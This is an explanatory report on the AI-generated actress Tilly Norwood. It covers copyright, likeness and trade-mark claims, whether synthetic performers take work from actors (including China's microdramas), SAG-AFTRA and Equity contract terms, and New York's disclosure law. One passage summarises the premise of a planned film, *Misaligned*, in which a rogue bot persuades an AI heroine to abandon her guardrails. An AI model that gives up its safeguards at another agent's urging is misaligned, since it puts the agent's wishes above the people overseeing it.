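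Data protection law may offer her more. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so if someone at Particle6 had uploaded Monroe's picture to make Norwood, the company would have needed a lawful reason, and she could seek compensation if it had none. The photographer might also have a copyright claim. British performers' rights would cover copying a recording in which she appeared, but not imitating how she smiles or turns her head. All of these claims require proof, beyond resemblance, that somebody used her material.

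The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the United States a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Its sponsors reintroduced the bill in both houses of Congress in April 2025. It does not appear to have become law by December 2026, and if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it. The bill covers highly realistic computer-generated representations that are "readily identifiable" as a particular person. It would help an actor whose face somebody had put into a film without permission, but it would do little about a synthetic performer that merely reminds some viewers of a real actor.

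### What Particle6 can own

Particle6's privacy policy describes the "imagery, videos, voice, personality, and likeness of Tilly Norwood" as intellectual property that the company manages. In *‘Tilly Norwood’: The AI actress spurring copyright wars* (2025), the intellectual property lawyer Aparna Watal examined this claim and noted that no court has tested it. The policy's wording does not itself establish ownership, and whether Particle6 can stop others from copying the character depends on which part they copy.

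US copyright protects only what a human being has created. The leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, arose when Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named his software as its only author. An appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, holding that a work must have a human author in the first instance. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Thaler had disclaimed any human contribution, so the court did not decide how much would have been enough.

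The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the result to count as its author, at least with the tools then available. Trying repeatedly doesn't change this, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the software draws them. People can still own what they contribute, including their own text or drawings that remain visible in the result, creative changes to it, and a creative arrangement of generated parts.

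Norwood's face is the hardest part to protect under copyright. Van der Velden said the work took 15 people, six months and 2,000 iterations, but copyright doesn't protect effort alone. In 2023 the Copyright Office refused to register a prize-winning picture for which Jason Allen had written at least 624 Midjourney prompts, because he would not disclaim the generated parts. But in January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had selected areas of a picture and regenerated them one at a time. Particle6's designers might have a claim to the arrangement of Norwood's eyes, mouth and hair if they worked that way and kept records, but probably not if they mostly picked the best result from each batch.

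Copyright can also protect a character separately from any one picture, as it does Batman. US courts ask whether the character is distinctive and whether people can recognise it by consistent traits wherever it appears. A pleasant brown-haired woman in her twenties isn't distinctive, and Norwood's teeth and freckles aren't consistent. More films with a settled appearance and personality would strengthen Particle6's claim, provided that people, rather than AI, wrote the traits that made the character recognisable.

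The finished videos are much more likely to be protected by copyright. In "Take the Lead", Van der Velden's movements, the editing and any lyrics that a person wrote are human contributions. Copyright would not cover the singing or melody that Suno generated, and Particle6 would have to disclaim those parts if it registered the video in the United States. "AI Commissioner" contains less human performance, but Van der Velden revised the script, and people chose and ordered the shots. Copying the whole sketch would probably infringe copyright, though copying one generated shot of Norwood looking out of a window might not.

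Copyright doesn't cover names, but Watal reports that "Tilly Norwood" is a registered trade mark in the United Kingdom. Particle6 can use the registration against sellers of unauthorised T-shirts or a rival "Tilly Norwood" film, within the kinds of goods and services that it lists. It can't prevent every use of the name, because British law allows people to use their own names honestly in business. A real woman called Natalie "Tilly" Norwood appeared with Ryan Reynolds in a Mint Mobile advertisement that mocked the character.

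The 15-page personality prompt is probably the company's strongest copyright, if Van der Velden wrote it herself. Particle6 can also protect it as confidential information as long as it keeps the text private. Copyright would cover only her wording, so a competitor could write its own prompt for a cheeky AI actress who enjoys small deceptions. The replies that a language model generates in conversation would have no human author, just like a generated picture.

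Sobhanian suggests that a coder could own rights in the algorithm behind a character like Norwood. In Norwood's case, that would mean Google, Runway and the other developers whose models Particle6 uses. Their terms commonly let customers keep whatever rights exist in the output, but a contract can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise.

Particle6, Van der Velden's company, may have a stronger copyright claim in Britain, where it is based. Unusually, British law protects computer-generated works that have no human author. Protection lasts 50 years, and the law treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. Particle6 would be an obvious candidate. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule fits the modern requirement that a work be original, and the government consulted in 2024 on abolishing the rule.

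So a rival who used the name or copied a whole video would run a serious legal risk. A rival who took a single still of the face, gave the character a different name and generated new films with her would be much harder to stop in the United States. Particle6 would then be complaining, much as Monroe does, that someone else's character has Tilly Norwood's face.

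## Whether AI performers take work from people

Most actors have no complaint against Particle6 over likeness, because nobody thinks Tilly Norwood looks like them, but they could still lose parts to the character. SAG-AFTRA said in September 2025 that such characters put actors out of work. Van der Velden says Tilly Norwood has created jobs.

### The two arguments

The critics' argument runs roughly as follows:

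1. A generated character can fill some parts for less than an actor costs.
2. Producers who are short of money will use one for those parts if contracts and audiences let them.
3. Most of those producers would otherwise have hired actors.
4. Actors therefore lose work, beginning with background and small parts.

Pierrepont expects producers to be most tempted to use AI performers in low-budget productions, advertising, gaming tie-ins and short online videos. They would save on pay and travel, avoid scheduling conflicts, and not have to insure against an actor's illness. Background parts are the easiest to generate, since a passer-by is on screen for a few seconds and doesn't need the same face in the next scene. Film-makers have been adding digital people to crowds since the 1990s.

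Small parts matter to actors for more than the pay, because newcomers use them to get credits and experience. Lisa Zambetti, a casting director, told Marie Claire that she would choose a human even for the part of "Cute Barista Serving Coffee". Casting a human also gives work to people off camera, since a digital barista needs no casting director, make-up artist, costumer or driver.

Van der Velden's argument starts from the same low costs:

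1. AI makes film and television cheaper to produce.
2. Many projects never get made, or lose scenes, because they cost too much.
3. Lower costs will get more of them made, and each one employs people.
4. Audiences still want to watch real people, so AI will become a third category beside live action and animation.
5. There will therefore be more work overall.

She told Marie Claire that producers on tight budgets ask writers to cut scenes, and that AI could supply those scenes instead. For example, Netflix co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said in July 2025 that the Argentine series *El Eternauta* had used generative AI to show a building collapsing and could not have afforded the shot with conventional effects. If he was right about the budget, AI added a shot without taking work from anyone.

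Van der Velden also compared AI with photography, telling Reuters that photography did not stop people from painting. Painting did survive, but photography took most of the trade from painters of miniature portraits, so an art form can last even when many of its artists have to find other work. She was more cautious when speaking to FEED, saying, "I can't say it's absolutely not going to change the industry."

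The two sides mainly disagree about what would have happened without AI. Suppose a tea company makes an advertisement with an AI-generated grandmother. An actress has lost a job if the company would otherwise have hired one, but nobody has if it would have shown a picture of the packet instead. The company may not know which it would have done, and outsiders can rarely find out.

More productions would not necessarily mean more work for actors. Screen Daily's *Tilly Norwood creator on "fascinating" backlash* reports the creator's forecast that AI will lead to a threefold increase in production. If 100 productions each employ actors for 60 days in total, that makes 6,000 days of work. With 300 productions, the total stays at 6,000 if each uses 20 days of acting, but falls by half, to 3,000, if each uses ten. Even an AI series that would never have been filmed can compete with filmed series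 for a broadcaster's money and the audience's time.

### What a 90% saving would require

On its website, Particle6 advertises "up to 90% cost reduction" through small gains at every stage of production, though another of its pages gives the figure as up to 80%. In April 2025, Van der Velden said the company was cutting costs by 60%, according to Drop Media's *You Won't Need a Crew to Make a Hit Show* (2025). In the same interview she spoke of "10x output for 10% of the cost", which taken literally would make each minute of video 99% cheaper. The company has published no budgets to support these figures, and the "up to" figures could come from a single advertisement that happened to suit the tools.

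The budget below is invented for illustration. It shows what a 90% saving would mean for a production that normally costs £1 million.

| Item | Cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cast | £200,000 | 20% |
| Crew | £350,000 | 35% |
| Sets, locations, equipment and travel | £250,000 | 25% |
| Editing, sound and effects | £100,000 | 10% |
| Writing, producing, insurance and overheads | £100,000 | 10% |

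Removing the whole cast saves at most 20%. Also removing the sets, locations, equipment and travel brings the saving to 45% and leaves £550,000. A 90% saving leaves only £100,000, so spending on the crew, editing, writing and everything else has to fall by 82%. The £100,000 must also pay for the AI tools and the people who operate them.

If the 90% claim is true for any production with a normal crew, it is mostly about camera operators, electricians, designers and drivers. Van der Velden came close to saying so in the Drop Media interview, where she predicted that one person would soon be able to make a £50 million film in a bedroom. She also said that AI would "create more jobs". Both can be true only if far more films are made. If one person replaces a crew of 200, it takes 200 such films to employ as many people as before.

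Her own experience with the character suggests smaller savings. Fifteen people spent six months creating it, and 18 worked on one music video. When Particle6 announced its first AI feature, she said that AI could support high-quality drama "only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time" (Considine, 2026, *Particle6 announces feature starring AI character*). Her statement is more believable than the 90% figure because it fits what the company has done, though it also suits a company trying to reassure film crews.

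Particle6 paid to create the character only once, however, so each new use lowers the average cost. If the work had cost £300,000, another invented figure, that would have been absurd for a two-minute sketch but would come to £10,000 each over 30 productions. An owner therefore has a strong reason to reuse the character in as many productions as possible, which is what worries actors.

The price of the tools could change too. Brendan Bradley, an actor, writer and director, told Marie Claire that most AI companies were running at a loss and would eventually pass their costs on to customers. He may be right about some of them, but the cost of a given level of AI performance has also been falling quickly. A producer who depends on one tool also runs the risk that its owner may withdraw it. OpenAI decided to close its video generator, Sora, less than six months after announcing a $1 billion deal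 with Disney that depended on it.

### What Particle6 has made

On 6 July 2026, Particle6 announced *Misaligned*, a comedy-drama with Norwood in the lead. The film is the company's own, so no outside producer chose the character over an actress. The heroine is an AI being in a digital world, the Tillyverse, until a rogue bot persuades her to abandon her guardrails. She becomes more famous as she becomes more human, and grows ashamed of having been built from the whole of humanity. Considine says that film and television professionals will work alongside AI specialists, and that the company will train those professionals in its methods.

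The film was still in early development when Reuters reported on it later that month. Van der Velden hoped to finish it within a year, although her tools could generate no more than 30 seconds of video at a time. Most shots in a modern film are much shorter than that, so the limit is likely to be less of a problem than keeping a face, a room and a performance consistent across a thousand or more shots.

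*Misaligned* is a fairly good example of a film that would not otherwise have been made, because Particle6 devised it as a showcase for Norwood. But human actors can play artificial beings. In *Her* (2013), the hero falls in love with an AI voiced by Scarlett Johansson, the star Van der Velden had wanted Norwood to follow. If another studio had made a film with the same plot as *Misaligned*, an actress would probably have played Norwood's part.

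The company's other feature is *Storm Dogs*, a family adventure in which five dogs carry a lost two-year-old, Poppy, home through a flooded English village and the surrounding countryside. The title comes from the official release quoted in *Tilly Norwood Creators Team With ‘Lion King’ Director Rob Minkoff* (Taylor, 2026); The A.V. Club called the film *Snow Dogs*. Minkoff is to be the creative lead, though GeekTyrant's *STORM DOGS Film Project Teams THE LION KING Director Rob Minkoff* described him as still in "advanced discussions" in September. Production is due to begin in 2027.

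Norwood does not appear in the announced plans for *Storm Dogs*. Ordinary cameras will film actors in every human role except Poppy. Particle6 says it is developing a process that transfers an actor's expressions, movements and timing to digital versions of Poppy and the dogs. Van der Velden's case for AI is stronger here than in *Misaligned*, because no responsible producer would put a real toddler in a flood. But a conventional production could have used twins to play Poppy in safe scenes, and trained dogs, doubles and digital effects for the rest. The AI version might therefore give some work to actors whose performances are transferred to the dogs, and take some from child performers, dog trainers and effects artists.

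Broadcasters have bought smaller programmes from the company. Hearst Networks commissioned *Straten van Toen* ("Streets of the Past"), a series of ten short episodes due to appear on The History Channel in the Netherlands in January 2026. Corjan Mol, a historical investigator, visits a modern street, and AI then places him in a scene from its past, such as the world's first stock exchange in Amsterdam. Advanced Television's *Hearst Networks commissions AI-led series from Particle6* (2025) does not mention Norwood.

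History programmes often hire costumed extras for scenes like these, so the generated merchants and resistance fighters might have taken a day's work from somebody. But on the budget of a short online series, the alternative was probably Mol talking over old engravings.

An earlier Particle6 series, *Two Sides of History*, aired on Sky History in September 2025. Its credits in Broadcast's *Particle6 founder Eline van der Velden on embracing tech* include a director of photography, an editor and two people responsible for producing and casting. The company used AI tools on that series too, so a production can use AI and still employ people in familiar crew roles. Of these four productions, only *Misaligned* casts Norwood.

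### The company's growth and its public grant

The best support for Van der Velden's claim about jobs is the hiring at her own company, Particle6. She told Reuters in July 2026 that its workforce had grown sixfold in six months. CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs* reports that the new staff include actors. In Zurich that September, she said the company had grown "eight-fold", but did not say whether she meant staff or income.

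Considine put the team at more than 30 in July. If that is the workforce Van der Velden meant, it had grown from about five. Some of them may have freelanced for the company before, because 18 people had already contributed to the music video in March. The jobs are real, but counting them doesn't reveal how many others disappeared elsewhere. When an advertiser moves a campaign from a conventional production company to Particle6, the work created at Particle6 is lost at the other company. A few dozen jobs is also a tiny number beside SAG-AFTRA's roughly 160,000 members.

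Public money became part of the argument in October 2025. Alexa Morden, an actor and podcast host, discovered that Particle6 had received a grant of about $161,000 (roughly £120,000) from the British Film Institute (BFI), which distributes government and lottery money to British film. In *Tilly Norwood Creator Claims No Funding From BFI Was Used*, Birks reports Morden's alarm that public funding could support "technology that literally replaces creatives".

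Van der Velden replied that the company had spent all of the grant on expanding abroad, including trips to trade markets, new intellectual property and an adviser on international business. She said she had paid for Xicoia and the character with her own money. No Film School's *Tilly Norwood's Creator Denies BFI Funding Was Used* reports that the BFI agreed the grant was entirely separate from the character and said it had not known of any plan for her when Particle6 applied.

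The BFI's original announcement supports them. It describes the award as funding to hire a head of international business development and to support marketing. Particle6 received the grant in November 2023, before Van der Velden set up Xicoia in February 2025.

No Film School found her explanation confusing, because Particle6 had taken credit for the character when Norwood launched. Xicoia also has a service agreement with Particle6, so it is unclear how much of the work Particle6's staff did. A grant for one part of a small company can free its other money for other uses, and only the accounts of both companies could show whether that happened. But there is no evidence that anyone spent the grant on Norwood, and the BFI did not knowingly fund the character.

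### Microdramas in China

China's microdramas offer a much larger test of the two arguments. These are serialised shows for phones, with episodes that usually last a minute or two. Until recently, producers filmed them with human casts, and the boom gave many young actors regular work. More than 95% of the new microdramas in the first quarter of 2026 were AI-generated, compared with almost none a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI is rewriting China’s filmmaking rulebook, but the script isn’t finished* (2026).

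The Financial Times counted 128,000 releases in that quarter, according to gen-ai.news' *AI-generated videos are already displacing actors and livestreamers across China's entertainment industry* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), a report from the Australian broadcaster ABC, cites government figures of about 1,600 new AI microdramas a day in the first half of the year.

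The 95% share can't show "near-total displacement", although the gen-ai.news summary treats it as a sign of that. Five per cent of 128,000 is 6,400, so producers still released about 70 microdramas a day without AI-generated casts. If they had released the same number a year earlier, AI would have added many shows without displacing any. Measuring any loss would require the number of live-action microdramas in both years and the size of their casts.

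By July 2026, Chinese actors' pay had fallen by more than half for leading actors and by an average of more than 80% for those in the middle ranks, according to figures from the state broadcaster CCTV. Extras were earning less than 100 yuan (about $14) a day. *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026) reports these figures in the Global Times, a state newspaper. The size of the fall suggests that AI shows have replaced some filmed ones rather than only adding to them.

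Actors describe the same change. Oksana, a 26-year-old who used to work on one short drama after another, told the ABC that many of the companies she knew had switched to AI and stopped filming. Luo Xinyuan, 21, came to Hengdian, China's largest film and television base, to make short dramas and now plays a martial arts heroine for visitors there. Actors also told the Financial Times that they had to hand over voice recordings and data on their appearance to keep working, and then lost their jobs anyway.

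AI is not the only possible cause. Chen also blames shrinking investment, and pay can fall when a boom that attracted thousands of newcomers ends. But the drop in investment is hard to separate from AI, since investors may have stopped paying for filmed dramas because generated ones were so cheap. The CCTV figures are reasonable evidence of a steep fall but poor evidence of its exact size, because they come without an explanation of how many actors they cover or how they were collected.

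China also supplies some of the best evidence for Van der Velden's position. Three people born after 2000 made *The Inverse Zone*, a thriller about monsters, and each of its first three episodes received more than a million likes on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Hu Hai, one of the three, said that small teams had little chance of making such a series before AI because filming was too expensive. The series therefore probably took no work from actors, although it employed none. *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026) describes both this success and the growing shortage of work for actors.

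The new jobs go largely to people with skills other than acting. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes a studio where former animators, cinematographers and effects artists help build systems that write, storyboard and generate short dramas. A cinematographer can apply an eye for composition to generated images, but an actor has less to contribute when the system generates the performance.

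Crews were still filming microdramas in China in June 2026, when CNN's *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China’s microdrama scene* (2026) described one at work on a basement set in Hengdian. But in October, China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026) reported that generated actors had also begun to appear in advertising and other commercial work because they are cheaper and easier to control. The following month, China's broadcasting regulator repeated its support for live-action microdramas and promised to act against AI productions that use people's faces and voices without permission, according to Jiang's *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (2026).

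This evidence makes it very likely that AI took a lot of work from Chinese microdrama actors in 2026. The same may not happen in Hollywood. Microdramas suit current video generators unusually well because they have small budgets and short scenes, and viewers watch them on small screens. Chinese actors also have no union that can strike over synthetic performers, as SAG-AFTRA can. Still, other kinds of production with similar budgets, such as cheap advertising, could change as quickly.

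### America, and the fall in production

Microdramas with human casts had also become a source of work in Los Angeles, and SAG-AFTRA introduced a special contract for them in October 2025. A year later, an actor licensed a digital likeness to a microdrama start-up, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in gen-ai.news' *Is selling an AI version of your face to this microdrama startup* (2026). The company trains a model on the actor's appearance and can then generate scenes without the actor on set.

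This is a digital replica and not a character like Norwood, so the actor at least gets paid. Van der Velden recommends something similar, and told FEED that actors should be ready to do motion capture and license digital versions of themselves. In the Drop Media interview, she described actors whose digital twins appear in several productions at once. That could pay well for someone with a famous face, but a producer who needs an anonymous barista has little reason to license a particular actor's likeness. A few popular replicas could also take parts that would once have gone to many different actors. One deal is not enough to predict how common any of this will become.

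Any estimate of the effect on American actors has to allow for a slump in filming that began before AI video was much use. FilmLA, which handles filming permits in Los Angeles, counted roughly 36,800 days of location shooting in 2022 and 23,500 in 2024, a fall of more than a third. Strikes stopped much of the work in 2023, streaming companies cut their spending, and productions moved to cheaper places. Generated performers can explain very little of this fall, because Veo 3, which could generate a talking character, did not appear until May 2025. FilmLA's figures measure days of filming rather than jobs, and they leave out productions that moved elsewhere.

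Surveys of employers have the opposite weakness, because they ask about AI directly but rely on opinion. For *Future Unscripted* (2024), the consultancy CVL Economics surveyed 300 entertainment executives. Three quarters said that generative AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or combine jobs in their part of the business. The Animation Guild and other organisations that represent creative workers commissioned the study, which forecast that AI would affect about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. The forecast did not measure actual job losses. The study covered the whole entertainment industry, including games and music, so it offers little evidence about actors in particular.

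A better measure would be the amount of human acting in each production. Researchers could compare similar series with similar budgets from before and after 2025, counting the days that each employed background performers and actors in small parts. Replacing extras with generated people would change that figure, but a fall in total production would not by itself. Some of the records needed already exist, because SAG-AFTRA's pension and health plans collect contributions based on members' earnings. The comparison would still miss advertisements and online videos made outside union contracts, where Pierrepont expects producers to be most tempted to use AI performers.

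## Union contracts and disclosure laws

A Hollywood studio that wants to cast Tilly Norwood has to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain with it over the casting. Since July 2026, the studio has also had to be ready to prove that the character adds something an actor could not. Particle6 has no obligations to the union when it makes its own film in Britain. An advertiser may owe a fee under a separate union contract, and in New York it has to tell viewers that the performer is synthetic.

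In the United States, most of these rules came from bargaining. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, called bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*).

### What the 2023 contract required

Under the contract that ended the 2023 strike, a signatory producer who wanted to use a synthetic performer had to go through these steps:

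1. Decide whether the rule applied. It covered a synthetic performer in a human role that would otherwise have gone to an actor under the contract. Studios had long generated dragons and other non-human characters without actors, and they could carry on doing so.
2. Notify the union. The clause set no deadline for this.
3. Give the union an opportunity to bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any".
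4. Answer any claim that it had broken the rule before an arbitrator, a neutral person who decides disputes in place of a court. The arbitrator could award only money.

"Consideration" is a legal term for what one side of a bargain gives the other. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024) told members that it can include more than pay, so the union could have asked, for example, for a promise to hire actors in other roles. But a producer could also cite the words "if any" to argue that no consideration was due.

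The union had no veto, because bargaining in good faith means negotiating seriously, and US labour law does not oblige either side to agree. A producer who gave notice and negotiated seriously could probably have gone ahead without an agreement. When the bulletin came out in April 2024, the union knew of no widespread plan to use synthetic performers and had not decided what to ask for if a producer gave notice.

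Justine Bateman, an actress and film-maker who had advised the union, thought the union should have got more. KCRW's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA’s contract’s AI language* quotes her complaint that the writers and directors had won definitions of their jobs as work done by humans, while the actors had not. With such a definition, the union could have argued that software cannot fill a human role on any terms. Crabtree-Ireland defended the deal as the best available.

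The rules for digital replicas were much firmer. A studio had to give an actress 48 hours' notice before scanning her, or tell her when it hired her if the scan was less than 48 hours away. It needed her written consent, with a reasonably specific description of any new scenes the replica would perform. The studio generally had to pay her for the number of days the replica's work would have taken her in person, plus residuals, the payments actors receive when a film or programme is shown again.

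This gave studios a reason to prefer synthetic performers. An invented woman may look as convincing on screen as a replica of a real actress, but only the replica required someone's consent and a payment from the studio.

The clauses on training data were weaker still. SAG-AFTRA and the producers agreed to meet regularly to discuss payment, "if any", for using performances filmed under the contract to train AI to create synthetic performers. The union could also ask each producer to meet at least twice a year to discuss the producer's plans for generative AI.

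None of this bound a company that had not signed a union contract. Particle6 could release "AI Commissioner" without telling SAG-AFTRA, and a Hollywood actor who objected had no contractual claim against the company. The union has some indirect influence abroad because its Global Rule One forbids members to work anywhere in the world for a producer without a union contract. If Particle6 wanted a SAG-AFTRA member to appear beside Norwood, it would have to sign a contract for that film, which would include the rules on synthetic performers.

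### The "Tilly tax"

Before the 2026 talks, the union considered removing the financial incentive to use synthetic performers. Swezey described the "Tilly tax" as a fee that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a real actor. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, people expected the union to propose that producers pay a compensation fund the amount a member would have earned in the role.

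If an actor would have earned $20,000, a studio casting Norwood would have paid $20,000 to the fund, plus whatever Particle6 charged. The studio would have saved nothing on the actor's pay but could have saved on travel, costumes and sets, so the tax would have protected actors better than crews. A drawback for actors is that a studio willing to pay the tax could have treated it as the price of permission to cast Norwood.

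The studios rejected the "Tilly tax". Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them. Studios have generally resisted writing rules for technology they have not begun to use, and that reluctance contributed to the breakdown of talks in 2023. The union accepted a film and television contract that has no such tax but includes a test of whether a synthetic performer is justified.

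Advertisers had already agreed to very similar terms in April 2025, a month before the character's first Instagram post. Marcus, Isselin and Faro (2025) explain them in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age*. Marcus was the chief negotiator for the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies. If a commercial has at least one human actor in a principal on-camera role, the producer must pay one and a half session fees (the basic payment for making a commercial) for each synthetic performer, plus contributions to the union's pension and health plans. The calculation also takes into account the fees a human would have earned while the advertisement ran.

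If the session fee were $1,000, advertisers who bargain through the committee would pay $1,199.50 for a human and $1,799.25 for a synthetic performer, including their 19.95% contribution to the plans. A digital replica also costs one and a half session fees, so an advertiser saves nothing on that fee by inventing a face instead of copying an actor's.

The rule sets no fixed fee when every performer in a commercial is synthetic. Instead, the producer and the union negotiate what contribution, "if any", goes to the benefit plans. An advertiser with one human performer and one synthetic one could therefore replace the human too, which would save her pay and turn the fixed fee into a negotiated one that might be zero.

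### The 2026 film and television contract

The union and the AMPTP began talks on 9 February 2026, paused in March while the studios negotiated with the writers, and reached a deal on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Fuster's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* (2026) reported that members ratified it on 4 June with 91.42% in favour on a turnout of 19.25%, so about 18% of eligible members voted for it. The low turnout may reflect contentment or indifference. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) noted that a walkout had never seemed likely.

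The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), written for its member agencies, gives the fullest public account of the AI clauses. The new contract's term for a character like Tilly Norwood is "Synthetic". It drops the word "performer", but the definition is essentially unchanged.

| | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the union | Required, with no deadline | Required, on a "strict" schedule |
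| Justification | None | "Significant additional value" to the film or programme |
| Alternatives the producer must consider | None | A live actor and a digital replica |
| Money an arbitrator can award | Damages only, with no stated measure | Damages that may exceed what an actor would have earned |
| Union veto | No | No |

The producers agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and stated that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings significant additional value. This wording is weak for a prohibition, but the union can seek damages if a producer breaks the commitment.

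The change to damages may be the most useful part. Suppose a studio secretly uses a synthetic performer in a role that would have paid $20,000. If the most it can lose is $20,000, breaking the rule costs no more than obeying it, apart from lawyers' fees. If it might have to pay several times that amount, it has a reason to comply. Nobody yet knows how much an arbitrator would award.

The contract has no agreed definition of "significant additional value". A producer will want to count money saved on an actor and spent on a better battle scene as added value. The union can argue that the value has to come from the synthetic performer itself, because otherwise every saving would qualify. The union's reading fits the wording better, but an arbitrator may have to decide.

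Comparing synthetic performers with digital replicas narrows the exception considerably. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that producers usually justify synthetic performers by pointing to scenes that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a human. A digital replica of an actor can perform those scenes too, and the actor has to consent and gets paid. He also mentioned characters who are themselves synthetic. This is a better argument for using Norwood, and it applies to the heroine of *Misaligned*.

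A studio may also be able to avoid the test by generating Norwood's face and body and hiring an actor to speak the lines, because a character voiced by a natural person does not meet the definition. The actor would have a job under the union contract, but the studio would not have to show that the generated body added anything. The same applies if the studio hires someone to play the role through performance capture. That is better for the union, because an actor then supplies the whole performance. If the actor only voices the character, the studio can replace most of an actress's work and pay only for a recording session.

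Crabtree-Ireland expected bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and thought the delay would discourage producers. A delay is expensive for a film with a cast under contract and a sound stage booked, but it matters less to a production that generates most of its footage, the kind most likely to use a synthetic performer.

Some members thought the test too vague to hold up and expected the studios to push its limits, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026). They also disliked the length of the contract, which runs to 30 June 2030, because the union cannot call a strike over AI before then. The studios had wanted four years instead of the usual three for stability. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) explains that the union agreed only after the employers made the extra year worthwhile.

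The critics have a point about the timing, since Veo 3 had been available for only about a year when members voted on a four-year contract. But a shorter contract would have helped only if the union could have won stricter terms in 2029, when synthetic performers may be more established and harder to remove. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that case-by-case bargaining lets both sides deal with real projects as the technology changes and could lead to more concrete rules next time.

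### Replicas, training and microdramas

The 2026 contract also closes several gaps in the rules on digital replicas. Studios can now build a replica from footage shot for the film instead of a scan, and the actor has the same protection either way. A studio may alter a performance without further consent if it stays substantially as "scripted", but that now refers to a script the actor received by the last day she performed the scene, so later rewrites don't count.

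The minimum payment for an independently created replica is now a day performer's rate, with residuals where a human performance would earn them. Previously, the actor and the studio could agree on any amount. The change could affect Xicoia's plan to put stars on screen as their younger selves, if a signatory studio used one of those replicas.

Other clauses deal with control of the copies:

- A studio needs a business reason for scanning someone, although it doesn't have to volunteer the reason.
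- It can't use a replica to replace an actor who is on strike if the use requires consent.
- It can't depict a child's replica nude or in simulated sex.
- If it transfers a replica to another company, it stays responsible for how that company uses it unless the union approves the new owner and the owner accepts the rules in writing.
- From July 2027, it will need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica. It did not need this before.

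The union gained little on AI training beyond a right to information. If a studio sells an outside company a licence to train a public, commercial AI model on performances made under the contract, it must notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence, including any payment. The clause does not cover a studio that trains its own private model on its own films, because the studio has not licensed anything to an outside company. The writers got a similar right to notice in April, and neither provision requires payment.

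Actors also have little contract protection in microdramas, the kind of production in which AI has probably displaced the most actors in China. An AMPTP member can currently make them under terms for online programmes that omit many normal protections and let it negotiate pay freely. The union may ask to discuss better terms once a company makes them on more than an experimental basis. If they can't agree, the union may publish advice for actors who negotiate on their own.

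SAG-AFTRA members ratified two contracts for television animation on 29 October 2026, with 94.5% in favour. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) mentions "enhanced protections" on AI but doesn't give the clauses. The term and pay rises match those of the film and television contract. The 2024 animation contracts had stated that "voice actor" includes only humans, which is close to what Bateman had wanted for screen actors. The AI question is different in animation because a studio might replace the actor's voice, and nobody mistakes a cartoon for a natural performer.

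### Equity's vote on scanning

Equity, the British actors' union, bargains with Pact, the trade association for independent producers, over film and television work. In December 2025, Equity asked its members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure adequate protection against AI. Turnout was roughly 75%, and about 99% of those who voted said yes.

The ballot was indicative, so it measured support but did not authorise industrial action. Members would have the legal protection that strikers have for refusing scans only if Equity held a formal postal ballot before calling on them to refuse. The union took the result into its negotiations with Pact. Those talks had not produced an agreement on AI when the vote closed.

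Refusing to be scanned could hurt producers quickly, since they use scans for stunts, crowds and visual effects. It would not directly stop Tilly Norwood, because Particle6 can generate the character without scanning anyone. But actors worried about synthetic performers could use it as leverage, with Equity refusing scans until producers agree to terms on AI training and on casting generated characters later.

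### New York's disclosure law

Unlike union contracts, which regulate how producers treat performers, New York's law regulates what advertisers tell the public. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it took effect in June 2026. Anyone who produces or creates an advertisement for a commercial purpose, and actually knows that it contains a synthetic performer, must conspicuously disclose this.

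The law's definition of a synthetic performer is broader than the union's. It also covers characters made with software other than generative AI, and it does not exclude characters that a person voices or plays. If Van der Velden played Norwood in a shampoo advertisement, as she played her in "Take the Lead", the character would still need a label in New York.

The duty has three main exceptions. It does not apply to audio advertisements, to advertisements where AI only translates a human performer's words, or to advertisements for films, television programmes, video games and similar works if the synthetic performer appears in the advertisement much as it does in the work. A trailer for *Misaligned* would therefore need no label, but an advertisement for Particle6's "Tilly" T-shirts would need one if it showed the character wearing them.

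The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. These sums are tiny for a national campaign, so a large advertiser is more likely to comply to avoid bad publicity and because adding a line of text costs almost nothing. The law does not prescribe the disclosure's wording or size, so companies can disagree about what counts as conspicuous. It also exempts broadcasters, newspapers and websites that only carry the advertisement.

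### The European Union's labelling duty

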